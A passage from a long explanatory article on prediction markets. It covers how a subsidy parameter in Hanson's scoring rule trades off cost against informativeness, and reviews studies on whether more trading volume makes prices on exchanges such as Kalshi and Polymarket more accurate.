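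The logarithmic rule can also cover combinations of events without raising the maximum loss. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and one market on all eight has a maximum loss of 100 × ln 8 = $207.94, the same as three separate markets in total. Traders could then bet, for example, that the council will approve the stadium if the mayor wins re-election. But computing the prices can become impractical when there are many questions.

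### How much to pay

The parameter b determines both how hard the price is to move and how much a trader can earn by correcting it.

| b | Cost of moving the price from 50¢ to 80¢ | Trader's expected gain if 80% is right | Sponsor's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.16 | $1.93 | $6.93 |
| 100 | $91.63 | $19.27 | $69.31 |
| 1,000 | $916 | $193 | $693 |
| 10,000 | $9,163 | $1,927 | $6,931 |

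With b = 10, a trader acting on a hunch can set the price to 80 cents for $9.16. Nobody will do an afternoon's research to earn $1.93. The market is still very thin at b = 100. The 500-contract order that raised the midpoint of the thin stadium book from 41 to 48 cents would raise the price here from 41 to 99 cents. A subsidised market always has a price, but it may only be the price the last trader accepted.

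To attract research that costs $500, the sponsor needs a much larger b. Research that will move an honest trader's estimate from 50% to either 30% or 70% pays for itself only if b is at least about 6,080. At that value, the sponsor expects to lose $500, which is the trader's expected profit before paying for the research, and could lose up to about $4,200.

When b is large, traders with little money can barely move the price. At b = 6,080, someone with $100 can raise it only from 50 cents to 50.8, even if they are certain of the outcome. The price will stay close to where the sponsor set it unless wealthier traders arrive. The subsidy also goes to whoever trades first, so two people who do the same research can't both recover its cost.

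The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* recommends choosing the subsidy parameter b according to how important the question is, and perhaps lowering it once key facts become public. It also notes that the sponsor of a public market pays for information that everyone else gets for free.

### Groups of three

Subsidies should matter most when there are very few traders. *Prediction Markets* (Healy, Linardi and colleagues, 2010) tested this with groups of three people. The figures here come from the researchers' earlier slides, *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008).

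The participants were Caltech undergraduates. In the simple task, the researchers secretly chose one of two coins, which came up heads 20% or 40% of the time. Each student saw a few private flips of that coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. The complex task used three coins, so there were eight possible results. Two of the coins tended to match, but the students didn't know which coin was which.

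Groups used an order book, Hanson's scoring rule, a racetrack-style betting pool or a repeated poll. In the poll, students stated their forecasts five times and saw the group's average after each round. They all earned the same amount, based on the final average. The table shows how far each method's forecasts were from what someone who had seen all the flips would calculate, so lower numbers are better.

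| Method | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |

With two outcomes, the scoring rule had the largest average error, although its differences from the other methods weren't statistically significant at the 5% level. With eight outcomes, it was clearly better than the order book and not significantly different from the poll.

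The order book failed in the complex task partly because three people couldn't keep eight contracts active. They made 46% of their trades in the two busiest contracts and only 8% in the two quietest. They even mispriced two outcomes whose chances anyone could work out without seeing a flip.

The scoring rule had a different weakness, because the last person to trade set the forecast. In the simple task, that forecast was worse than average in 18 of 32 rounds. The last report in the poll was worse than average in 28 of 32, but averaging it with the others reduced that number to eight.

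None of the methods did well in absolute terms. Even the poll beat a forecast based only on the game's rules in just 41% of rounds with two outcomes and 31% of rounds with eight. The order book never beat that forecast in rounds with eight outcomes. A subsidy gives three inexperienced students a reason to report what they think, but it doesn't make them good at interpreting evidence.

### An order book and a scoring rule side by side

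Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared the two kinds of market on a larger scale. They used data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In its third season, the organisers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to an order-book market or a scoring-rule market with b = 250. Both used play money and covered the same 147 questions, on subjects such as geopolitics and economics. The typical question drew about 80 traders in the order-book market and 74 in the scoring-rule market.

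The scoring-rule market had an average Brier score of 0.211, compared with 0.245 for the order book. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so its values are about twice those on the scale used earlier.) A 14% improvement from changing only the trading mechanism is substantial, and because forecasters were assigned randomly, better forecasters are unlikely to explain it.

Atanasov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to questions with few traders, as Hanson's theory predicts. The order book's worst relative results came from questions with fewer than 100 traders. But the correlation between the gap and the number of traders was only 0.17, people chose which questions to trade, and the correlation's reported sign doesn't match how the accompanying graph defines the gap. The evidence on timing is somewhat better. The order book did worst early in a question's life and had almost caught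 up by the end, although the gap looked roughly constant when the researchers counted days to settlement instead.

The forecast in both markets was the last price at midnight. On an order book, that price could come from an old trade and no longer be on offer, whereas the program would always trade at its last price. This may account for some of the difference. The experiment also can't show whether the improvement would justify a real subsidy, since the program's losses were in play money.

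### Markets inside companies

Companies often limit their markets to employees, which keeps the number of traders small. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) covers markets at Google, Ford and a producer of basic materials. Ford and the materials company used Hanson's rule, while Google used an order book with no automated market maker.

Ford's market predicted weekly sales of six vehicle models. Its average squared error was 25% lower than the company expert's, although a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The markets at the other two companies were also more accurate than the experts who had helped to design the contracts, but those experts may have put less effort into their estimates.

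The companies paid very little for these forecasts. Google's prizes came to $10,000 per quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Ford gave away a few $100 gift cards. The materials company offered only recognition, yet 57 of the 58 people it invited took part, and they averaged 220 trades each. Employees learn many of the relevant facts at work, so a company may need to reward them only for revealing what they know, which is much cheaper than paying outsiders to find out.

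Employees also have biases that outsiders might correct if they could trade. Google's traders were too optimistic about the company's projects. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They tended to bet on success and earned no consistent profit, so their inside access didn't make them reliable forecasters. More experienced traders bet against the optimism, which faded over time.

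Ford's employees overrated possible new car features. Contracts on whether a feature would appeal to a focus group were far too expensive when priced below 70 cents. The same pattern appeared when Cowgill and Zitzewitz excluded the first 25, 50 or even 100 trades in each contract. They had suspected that the contracts were overpriced because the program started them at 50 cents and a few small trades might not have moved the price far enough. In the abstract of the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) mention optimism only at Google.

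Secrecy limits what companies can ask in internal markets. Atanasov and colleagues quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on why one of its market projects stopped. The most useful questions were so sensitive that "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". Google later started a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

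### Betting on scientific results

Researchers have also set up small markets on whether scientific studies will replicate, that is, give the same result when repeated. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research...* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) summarises four such projects, which had 45 to 114 traders per market round. Final prices were on the correct side of 50 for 76 of 104 studies, or 73%. Surveys correctly predicted 68 of 103, or 66%, and the difference could be due to chance.

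Viganola and colleagues then gave researchers a harder task, asking them to forecast the results for 22 hypotheses about how groups innovate before another team tested them with an online game. They aimed for at least 50 traders, but only 39 traded. The market used Hanson's rule with b = 50.

The prices predicted poorly. They averaged 58%, but the data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses. The typical error was 50 percentage points, the same as always forecasting 50%. The correlation between final prices and results was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. A survey of the same people did no better, with a correlation of 0.14.

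The rewards may have been too small to encourage much thought. Each trader received 10,000 points, worth $25, to spend across all 22 yes-or-no markets, and a winning contract paid 100 points. A trader who rightly moved a price from 50 to 80 would have used almost half of their points and expected to earn about $2.40.

The question may also have been too hard to forecast well, however much traders were paid. Forecasters of replications can look at the strength of the original evidence, which is a good guide to whether a result will hold up. The new hypotheses had no original result to examine. Paying people more might have led them to study the theories more carefully, but they would still have lacked the most useful information.

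Some of the error came from using the final price, which depends heavily on who happened to trade last when there are so few traders. When Viganola and colleagues instead used the average price over the second half of the trading period, the correlation rose to 0.48, and the market's forecasts were more accurate than the survey's. They had planned this check in advance because prices in similar markets tended to fluctuate after the first few days.

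### When a poll works as well

In the fourth season of the intelligence tournament, Atanasov and colleagues compared scoring-rule markets with polls in which teams discussed the questions before each member gave a forecast. The elite forecasters had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. The table gives average Brier scores for 136 questions, again on the scale from 0 to 2.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
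|---|---|---|
| Scoring-rule market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The polls were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Choosing better forecasters improved the scores by about 21%, even though the elite groups were less than a third the size of the ordinary ones. Many elite forecasters had chosen which method to use, so that comparison is less reliable than the one from the third season, when forecasters were assigned at random.

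The organisers of these polls averaged people's answers, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50% by raising the odds to a power. The two traders with independent evidence in the earlier example had an average belief of 70%, but the best combined estimate was 84%. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, as the organisers did for the ordinary teams, changes 70% to 78%. The right power depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which the organisers had to estimate from earlier seasons.

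Traders in a market can do this themselves. One moves the price to 70 cents, and the other, realising that the move reflects independent evidence, raises it to 84. But traders may not have the money or confidence to move the price that far. Elite traders' prices were too close to 50 cents, and the correction the organisers used for the elite polls would have improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161. A smaller b might also have helped, because the same trades would have moved prices further.

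A poll is therefore a good substitute when the sponsor knows whom to ask, can persuade them to update their answers and has past results to help combine those answers. Skilled people are also easier to identify in a poll than in a market. Ordinary forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can determine someone's ranking. In the polls, a simple average of as few as 24 to 28 elite forecasters was more accurate than the best weighted average of the 430 ordinary ones.

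A market has the advantage when the sponsor doesn't know who has the information, because people can choose the questions they know most about and trade as soon as they learn something new. That advantage shrinks as the number of traders falls. If only one person trades, Hanson's market simply pays that person for a forecast.

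## Whether more trading goes with more accurate prices

Neither theory nor evidence clearly shows that prices become more accurate as more people trade, although supporters of prediction markets usually expect them to. According to Asterisk, theory and practice both show that "more bettors make markets more accurate". In theory, money from uninformed bettors can fund research that would otherwise be unprofitable, but these bettors don't improve prices when the facts are free, and they can make prices worse when informed traders run short of money. The evidence is mixed, partly because busy and quiet markets differ in many ways besides volume.

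### Why a simple comparison misleads

People trade most on famous questions whose outcome is in doubt. Suppose a contract on a close presidential race costs 50 cents and attracts $1 billion in trades, while a contract on a hopeless candidate costs 2 cents and attracts $300. If both prices are exactly right, the busy market will have a Brier score of 0.25 and the quiet one will average about 0.02, where lower is better. A researcher who compared only these scores would wrongly conclude that trading makes prices worse, because the busy market's question was harder to predict.

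Comparing early prices with late ones can exaggerate how much trading improves accuracy. Prices usually become more accurate as an event approaches because more of the facts become public, and trading increases over the same period. Purchases on Kalshi's election markets grew from $0.3 million on October 4, 2024 to $114 million on election day, and Crane and Strumpf report that the last five days of the campaign accounted for 63% of the total.

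A third problem is that researchers often use a contract's final volume, which nobody knows at the time of the forecast. Suppose two contracts both cost 80 cents a week before settlement, and each has traded 10,000 times. One settles YES. A scandal changes the expected outcome of the other, which trades 500,000 times in its last few days and settles NO. The squared errors of the 80-cent forecasts are 0.04 and 0.64, so the contract with the higher final volume has a much worse forecast. But the scandal caused the extra trading, and a reader couldn't have told the two markets apart a week earlier.

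In an undergraduate thesis, *Trading Volume and Forecast Accuracy in Kalshi Prediction Markets*, Smole (2026) found that the relationship between volume and accuracy depends on when volume is measured. Among contracts equally far from settlement, those that had traded more by the time of the forecast had more accurate prices. When Smole used final volume instead, the relationship reversed. Prices were usually well calibrated close to settlement, but further from it, low-volume markets were substantially worse calibrated than others.

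This is some of the more direct evidence that higher trading volume improves accuracy, although it doesn't prove that trading caused the improvement. Questions that attract early trading also attract polls, journalists and professional forecasters, and a trader can copy a published forecast without adding information.

### Wide and narrow spreads on TradeSports

Tetlock tried to avoid these problems by studying contracts that lasted only a day. A computer program recorded the order books on TradeSports roughly every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. The sample contained 247,613 snapshots of 46,670 contracts on sports events and stock indices, such as whether the Yankees would win a game or the Dow would close at least 50 points up. Each contract paid $10, which the exchange divided into 100 points.

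Tetlock measured liquidity, or ease of trading, by the spread, the number of contracts on offer near the current price, and the volume so far. These measures were only loosely related. Across the whole sample, the correlation between spread and volume was only −0.01, because financial contracts had more volume than sports contracts but wider spreads. Within each group it was somewhat stronger, at −0.10 for sports and −0.21 for finance.

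To test calibration, Tetlock compared favourites, priced at 40 points or more, with long shots below 40. The table shows how much better the favourites did on average, in points per contract. If prices were well calibrated, the difference would be zero.

| Spread | Sports contracts | Financial contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point or less | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| More than 1, up to 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| More than 3, up to 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
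| More than 5 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The errors don't get smaller towards the top of the table, as they should if easier trading improved calibration. The narrowest spreads go with the largest errors, but the 6.1 comes from only 839 snapshots and could easily be several points too high or too low. The result also depends on the measure, since the financial contracts with the most depth had almost no favourite-longshot bias. The safest reading is that Tetlock found no sign of better calibration in liquid markets, but no good evidence of worse calibration either.

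### Did liquidity make prices less informative?

More surprisingly, Tetlock found that discrimination appeared to get worse as trading became easier. A simple comparison couldn't show that easier trading was the cause, because market makers cancel their orders when they expect news, which widens spreads just before prices become more informative.

Tetlock therefore looked for an instrument, which is economists' term for an outside influence, that changed liquidity but had nothing to do with the event itself. For example, a busy evening of basketball can distract people from a contract on the Dow but carries no information about where the Dow will close. When sports trading was heavy, TradeSports' financial contracts became harder to trade and their prices moved further from 50. The effect held for all three measures of liquidity in financial contracts, but only for depth in sports contracts.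 To illustrate, Tetlock compares a financial contract priced at 75 points with a 2-point spread to one priced at 83 points with a 4-point spread.

Tetlock inferred discrimination from the prices alone, which is the weak point of the analysis. The measure was price × (100 − price), which is 2,500 at a price of 50 and falls to zero at 0 or 100. A lower number means a more informative price only if the price is well calibrated. In the earlier example of ten events, moving the prices from 80 and 20 cents to 95 and 5 separated the events no better and made the Brier score worse. Tetlock's measure would fall from 1,600 to 475, which would count as a big improvement. In a thin market, a single careless order can push a price away from 50 in the same way.

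A difference in calibration could also produce part of the result. The favourite-longshot bias pulls prices towards 50, so a favourite that should trade at 80 points might trade at 77, which raises the measure from 1,600 to 1,771. If the bias is larger in liquid markets, as some of Tetlock's figures suggest, their prices will look less informative than they are. This arithmetic contradicts Tetlock, who thought the problem would work in the opposite direction. The effect is probably too small to explain the whole result, since a typical change in liquidity moved the measure by 200 to 600 in financial contracts.

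Tetlock's explanation is that some market makers leave their offers in place when news arrives, which is plausible whatever the true size of the result. If a reporter learns that the council will approve the stadium, takers have to buy all 30,000 contracts at 42 cents in the deep order book before the best ask rises to 43. In the thin book, buying the first few hundred contracts would raise it to 58. On TradeSports, when trades came in quick succession during an event, takers made a little over 1% on average and makers lost as much. Copying the last taker's trade was also profitable, so prices were adjusting too slowly. Before events began, makers earned about 1%, and their standing offers kept uninformed orders from moving the price too far.

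Depth can therefore keep noise from moving a price, but it can also slow the price's adjustment to news. Which effect is larger may differ between exchanges. On TradeSports, takers tended to sell overpriced long shots, so standing bids slowed the correction, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found that takers on Kalshi lost the most when they bought long shots.

These findings don't cover the thinnest markets. Tetlock dropped any snapshot in which fewer than 10 contracts had traded, fewer than 10 were on offer, or the spread exceeded 10 points, because such markets had no well-established price to test. The excluded snapshots made up 5% of the exchange's volume, but they may have covered a much larger share of its markets, since quiet markets contribute little volume. The thin stadium book, with a 6-cent spread and contracts worth a little over $100 on offer near the midpoint, would have been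 close to the limit. Tetlock's results were stronger under stricter limits, but we can't tell from this what happened in the excluded snapshots.

The contracts were also on subjects with plenty of free information, where Kyle's model predicts that volume will make little difference. But the tennis study mentioned earlier used a similar distraction and found that prices became less informative when a rival event drew bettors away, so Tetlock's result for the Dow can't be a general rule.

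### What it means to get 67% of markets right

The best-known recent figures seem to show that the biggest exchange, Polymarket, is the least accurate. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

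"Better than chance" here means roughly that the outcome with the higher price happened. This is a poor test of whether prices are accurate probabilities. If the favorite in every market on an exchange cost 67 cents and the prices were perfectly calibrated, the exchange would get 67% of its markets right. Another exchange could get 93% right by listing only races with obvious winners.

Kalshi made a version of this objection. Its spokesman Jack Such told DL News that the proper test was calibration, on which Kalshi was "almost perfectly accurate" (*Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*). But well-calibrated prices can still be useless if they don't separate events that happen from events that don't. DL News reports that Clinton and Huang also used Brier scores, which take this into account.

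The same issue came up in August 2026, when a candidate with a 95% chance on Kalshi lost a Wisconsin primary. One of Kalshi's founders replied that "5% is not 0%" (Fortune, 2026). That is correct, but it also means a platform can't cite its correct calls as proof of accuracy if it dismisses its misses as bad luck.

A high accuracy rate can also hide the failures that matter most. *Whether Is Not When* found that 74% of the yes-or-no markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026 resolved NO, so always predicting NO would have been right 74% of the time. Polymarket has advertised 90.4% accuracy one month before settlement, but in a sample of 208 geopolitical events that did happen, prices were on the right side of 50% in only 56% of cases a day before the first reports. Prices were correct for all 51 central bank decisions in a comparison group. The difference has more to do with the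 kind of question than with how much people traded, because central banks announce their meeting dates and usually hint at their decisions.

Differences between questions also explain much of the gap in accuracy between exchanges. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche contracts, such as those on an exact winning margin or the words in a speech, and that these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

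PredictIt's lead looks doubtful when the exchanges are compared on the same forecasts. In Crane and Strumpf's figures for the last month of the presidential race, PredictIt's average Brier score was 0.219, worse than Polymarket's 0.166 and Kalshi's 0.185. PredictIt put Donald Trump's chance at 53% on average, and Polymarket put it at 59.5%. A tally of right and wrong calls counts both as correct, but Polymarket's price was closer to the outcome. In two Senate races that PredictIt and Kalshi both listed, their scores were almost equal. PredictIt's 93% is therefore probably due more to the questions it listed than to better prices, and broad question categories are too crude to remove the differences between the exchanges' questions.

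### The same races with more and less money

A fairer way to compare busy and quiet markets is to measure both against the same poll-based model. The model and the market face the same uncertainty on a given race, so a race that is hard to predict should make both less accurate. Crane and Strumpf's figures for 2024 allow this comparison with FiveThirtyEight's model.

| Contests | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | FiveThirtyEight's Brier score |
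|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's advantage over FiveThirtyEight shrinks as less money is traded, and Kalshi does worse than FiveThirtyEight in the races with the least money. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what someone would have earned by using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices. Before fees, this person would have lost 92 cents of every dollar bet on the national race, but gained 5 cents per dollar on the Senate races and 58 cents on the House districts. They cite a 2025 study by Sethi and colleagues that also found that some statistical models beat a prediction market in less visible races.

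The pattern is what one would expect if money attracts research, but it comes from a single election. The national race provides only one outcome to score. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57%, while the models were close to 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models about 0.25, and the top row would have shown the models as more accurate. The state results were not independent of the national outcome, because the same polling error affected many states at once. The House district contracts traded for only six days.

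Kalshi's election trading volume exceeded $2.5 billion for the November 2026 midterms, compared with $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). The markets correctly favoured the Democrats to win both chambers but did not predict Annie Andrews' victory in South Carolina.

The extra money didn't make the markets consistently more accurate than forecasters. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the race and did better only near election day, as the forecasts and polls went out of date. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that the Times found his site's forecasts better calibrated than Kalshi's and Polymarket's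 prices, though he has an obvious interest in the result. The markets' late improvement could reflect heavier trading, but it could equally reflect their ability to respond to news not yet included in the models.

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. That is less impressive than it sounds for American congressional elections, because many of those races are easy to predict. If 420 of 470 races were certain, someone who called those correctly and tossed a coin for the other 50 would be right about 95% of the time.

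### One contract with several prices

Researchers can find some pricing errors before the outcome is known. If the same contract costs 53 cents on one exchange and 60 on another, at least one price is wrong as a probability. Clinton told DL News that such price differences were the real point of the paper, rather than the percentage of correct calls.

Clinton and Huang found that prices for identical presidential contracts differed between exchanges, and that daily price changes on different exchanges were only weakly related. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should together have cost about $1, since one of them was almost certain to pay. According to Good Authority, they did not on 62 of the last 65 days of the campaign. Opportunities to profit from such gaps were most common in the final two weeks, when trading was heaviest.

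Costs and limits can keep a price gap open even if everyone has noticed it. At the average prices above, a trader could have bought Trump on PredictIt for 53 cents and bet against him on Polymarket for 40.5 cents, for a guaranteed profit of 6.5 cents before fees. But PredictIt's $850 cap limited this trade to about 1,600 contracts and the profit to about $100. Many traders also couldn't legally use both exchanges. The gap shows that at least one of the prices was a poor probability estimate, but it doesn't prove that traders were careless.

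According to DL News, Clinton and Huang also found that in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. They interpret this as traders overreacting to each other. In a thin market, the spread between buying and selling prices is a simpler explanation. If one taker buys at 44 cents today and another sells at 38 tomorrow, the last trade price falls by 6 cents although no one has changed their mind. The spread can't explain large reversals in the main presidential contract, where it was narrow, but it may have contributed to reversals in smaller contracts.

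Some of the odd movements may have been reasonable. DL News mentions that contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and a Republican win by the same margin sometimes rose or fell together. Both should rise if traders decide the election will be less close than they thought but don't know which side will benefit.

On this evidence, heavy trading doesn't guarantee consistent prices, but it does seem to go with prices that move sooner. Dubach cites a 2026 comparison in which Polymarket's prices tended to move before Kalshi's around the 2024 presidential election, and in politics and entertainment generally. Kalshi's prices moved first in sport, and when its share of trading was higher.

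### Political prices that are too close to 50

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) shows that prices aren't better calibrated in subjects that attract more trading, contrary to what we would expect if volume were the main influence on accuracy. The paper uses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, to estimate how far the odds implied by a price had to change to match what happened.

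The correction works like the one the intelligence tournament's organisers applied to their polls. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives about 4.7 to 1, or 83%. A power of 1 means the price needs no such correction. Prices are too close to 50 cents if the power is above 1, and too extreme if it is below 1. Le also allows for a general tilt towards YES or NO, which this example leaves out. The table gives the powers for Kalshi.

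| Subject | Median trades per contract | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 76 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 74 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 60 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 38 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

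The typical political contract traded the most and had the worst calibration, while the typical cryptocurrency contract traded the least and was close to perfectly calibrated in its last day. A political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before settlement had a probability nearer 83%, and the same tendency appeared on Polymarket. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which traders have limited money, would produce this pattern, but Le thinks strong disagreement between partisans may be responsible.

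Political prices still had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119, compared with 0.156 to 0.185 for the others. They separated events that happened from events that didn't well enough to outweigh their poor calibration. A reader who knew about the calibration error could have improved the score further by moving the prices away from 50.

Le also compared trades by size. In Kalshi's political markets, large trades happened at less well calibrated prices, with a power of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Kyle's model might suggest the opposite, because its informed traders place larger orders when they know the price is further from the truth. The difference between large and small trades persisted at every distance from settlement, but it didn't hold up reliably on Polymarket and was absent in sport. It also doesn't show whether accuracy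 rises with volume, since a large order can occur in a quiet market.

These estimates are less precise than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades may depend on one election night. Le had only about 850 separate groups of political contracts. When Le allowed for this, roughly half of the variation in the estimated powers was noise. The finding about politics still held, but the exact corrections may not apply to the next election. Le also left out contracts with fewer than 10 trades, as well as prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents.

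### Inflation forecasts from a handful of traders

Comparing many markets on the same subject removes some of these differences. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a former market maker for Kalshi's trading arm, compares contracts on US consumer price inflation. Kalshi lists several contracts for each monthly release, for example on whether prices rose by at least 0.2% or at least 0.3%. Together, the contracts' prices imply a forecast and a range of uncertainty around it.

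The essay covers 149 sets of contracts from June 2021 to January 2026, with trading volumes ranging from 7 contracts to more than 11 million. The typical forecast missed by about 0.1 percentage points. Volume explained less than 1% of the variation in the size of the errors.

The history behind these figures suggests how a quiet market can stay accurate. In 2022, when inflation was in the news, casual traders bought and sold hundreds of thousands of contracts per release. A few people built detailed statistical models and won money from the casual traders, and most of those who lost eventually left. By the middle of 2024, some releases attracted only 12,000 contracts, and perhaps five or ten serious traders remained. Their models were already built, so each new forecast took about an hour, and a few hundred dollars was enough to keep them interested. When the brokerage Robinhood brought in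 new customers in 2025, volume rose to 11.4 million contracts on one release, but accuracy changed little.

The figure of under 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of any month's error comes from surprises that nobody could have forecast. The estimated effect of ten times as much volume was a reduction in error of about 13%, but the data are uncertain enough that the true effect could be anything from a 33% reduction to a 12% increase. A 33% reduction would be valuable, but the essay's data can't distinguish it from no effect.

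The result is also less clear because inflation became steadier, and so easier to forecast, over the same period in which trading collapsed and then recovered. In addition, the essay excludes 28 sets of contracts that didn't have at least two thresholds on each side of the actual inflation figure. This rule probably drops the months when inflation was most surprising, which is when a thin market might have been least accurate.

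The forecasts were also too confident. The actual figure fell within two standard deviations of the forecast 86% of the time, compared with about 95% for well-calibrated forecasts. Figures outside that range were nearly three times as common as the prices implied. The essay mistakenly describes this as slight underconfidence.

Its author concludes that experts will correct a market's price only if there is enough trading for them to earn a worthwhile profit, and that trading beyond this minimum adds little. The minimum number of contracts is the profit an expert needs divided by the error in the price. An expert who wants $500 and finds a price that is 20 cents too low must be able to buy 2,500 contracts. In practice the number is closer to 5,000, because the price rises as the expert buys and the average gain is only about half the original error.

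A threshold would reconcile several of the results, because researchers who study only markets above it will find that volume hardly matters, even if it matters a great deal below. The threshold also depends on the subject. Inflation figures come out on a fixed monthly schedule, with their components published, so an expert can spread the cost of a model over many bets. A regulator's ruling on one small company has no such schedule or data, and the expert would have to recover the whole cost from a single contract.

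More trading can also make prices less accurate when experts can't keep up with it. In the essay, an election trader known as Lost Zemblan says that election prices became less accurate as volume grew, because the newcomers made bad bets and there were too few elections for many people to develop reliable methods. This is one trader's impression, but Lost Zemblan profits from other people's errors and would notice if they became rarer.

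### Low volume, few traders and an empty book

Most of the disagreement comes from treating several different conditions as one. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that low volume can mean a price is already right. *Minimum Viable Liquidity* quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who argues that some markets see little trading because accurate prices give traders no reason to put in new money.

Hall and Elliot Paschal classed 98.7% of political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket as ghost towns, with wide spreads and almost nobody to trade with. Overall, their prices were still close to well calibrated, but pooled results can be misleading here too. If many of the contracts are on things that plainly won't happen, a price of 2 cents will be about right without anyone having thought hard about it. Good calibration on those contracts is little evidence that a 40-cent price is accurate when the outcome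 is in doubt.

A market with few traders can have either high or low volume. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that 1% of wallets held 68% of Polymarket's midterm betting as of August, so the price depended on a small group even though the sums were large. The 2024 inflation market also had a small group of traders, but they bet small sums. Its forecast depended on those traders having good models and checking one another's work. Five traders who had all read the same newspaper article would have produced the same volume and a worse forecast. Fake volume makes it even harder to tell how many people are behind a price, because one person can appear to be many traders.

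A market with a nearly empty order book may not have a meaningful price at all. If the best bid is 5 cents and the best offer is 95, the midpoint is 50 cents, but nobody has offered to trade near that price.

Researchers mostly avoid this difficulty by leaving such markets out. Tetlock excluded spreads above 10 points, Bürgi and colleagues excluded final spreads above 20 cents, and Le required at least 10 trades. Their finding that prices are often accurate in quiet markets applies to quiet markets that still had orders in the book. Sorting contracts by volume wouldn't have identified the markets without orders, since a contract can trade millions of times before its market makers leave.

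## How the depth of prediction markets compares with financial markets

Economists estimated probabilities from financial markets long before Kalshi opened. They use interest rate futures to estimate what traders expect the Federal Reserve to do, and options to get a rough probability that a share price or currency will pass a given level. These markets are far deeper than nearly all prediction markets. Comparing the two gives a sense of how thin prediction markets are and, where both cover the same event, whether the thinner one forecasts worse.

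### Spreads

Dubach found that in early 2026, the typical spread on Polymarket contracts priced near 50 cents was 4% of the midpoint, as with a bid of 49 cents and an ask of 51. A trader who bought at 51 cents therefore paid 2% more than the midpoint. On heavily traded American shares, the equivalent cost is less than 0.1%.

The table gives the median spread at different prices, with a conversion to cents at the middle of each range.

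| Midpoint | Markets | Spread as share of midpoint | Spread in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10¢ | 33 | 18.2% | 0.9¢ |
| 10–20¢ | 18 | 13.4% | 2.0¢ |
| 20–30¢ | 18 | 7.5% | 1.9¢ |
| 30–40¢ | 21 | 25.8% | 9.0¢ |
| 40–60¢ | 398 | 4.0% | 2.0¢ |
| 60–70¢ | 27 | 4.4% | 2.9¢ |
| 70–80¢ | 12 | 4.3% | 3.2¢ |
| 80–90¢ | 15 | 2.2% | 1.9¢ |
| Above 90¢ | 4 | 0.5% | 0.5¢ |

Dubach suggests that spreads on long shots are so wide because market makers want more compensation for the risk of holding them. But much of the pattern comes from measuring the spread as a percentage of a small price. In cents, the typical spread below 10 cents was about half the spread near 50. The percentage still matters to people who buy long shots, since paying half a cent too much for a 5-cent contract wastes a tenth of the stake. Most rows cover few markets, which may be why the figure for 30 to 40 cents differs so much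 from the others.

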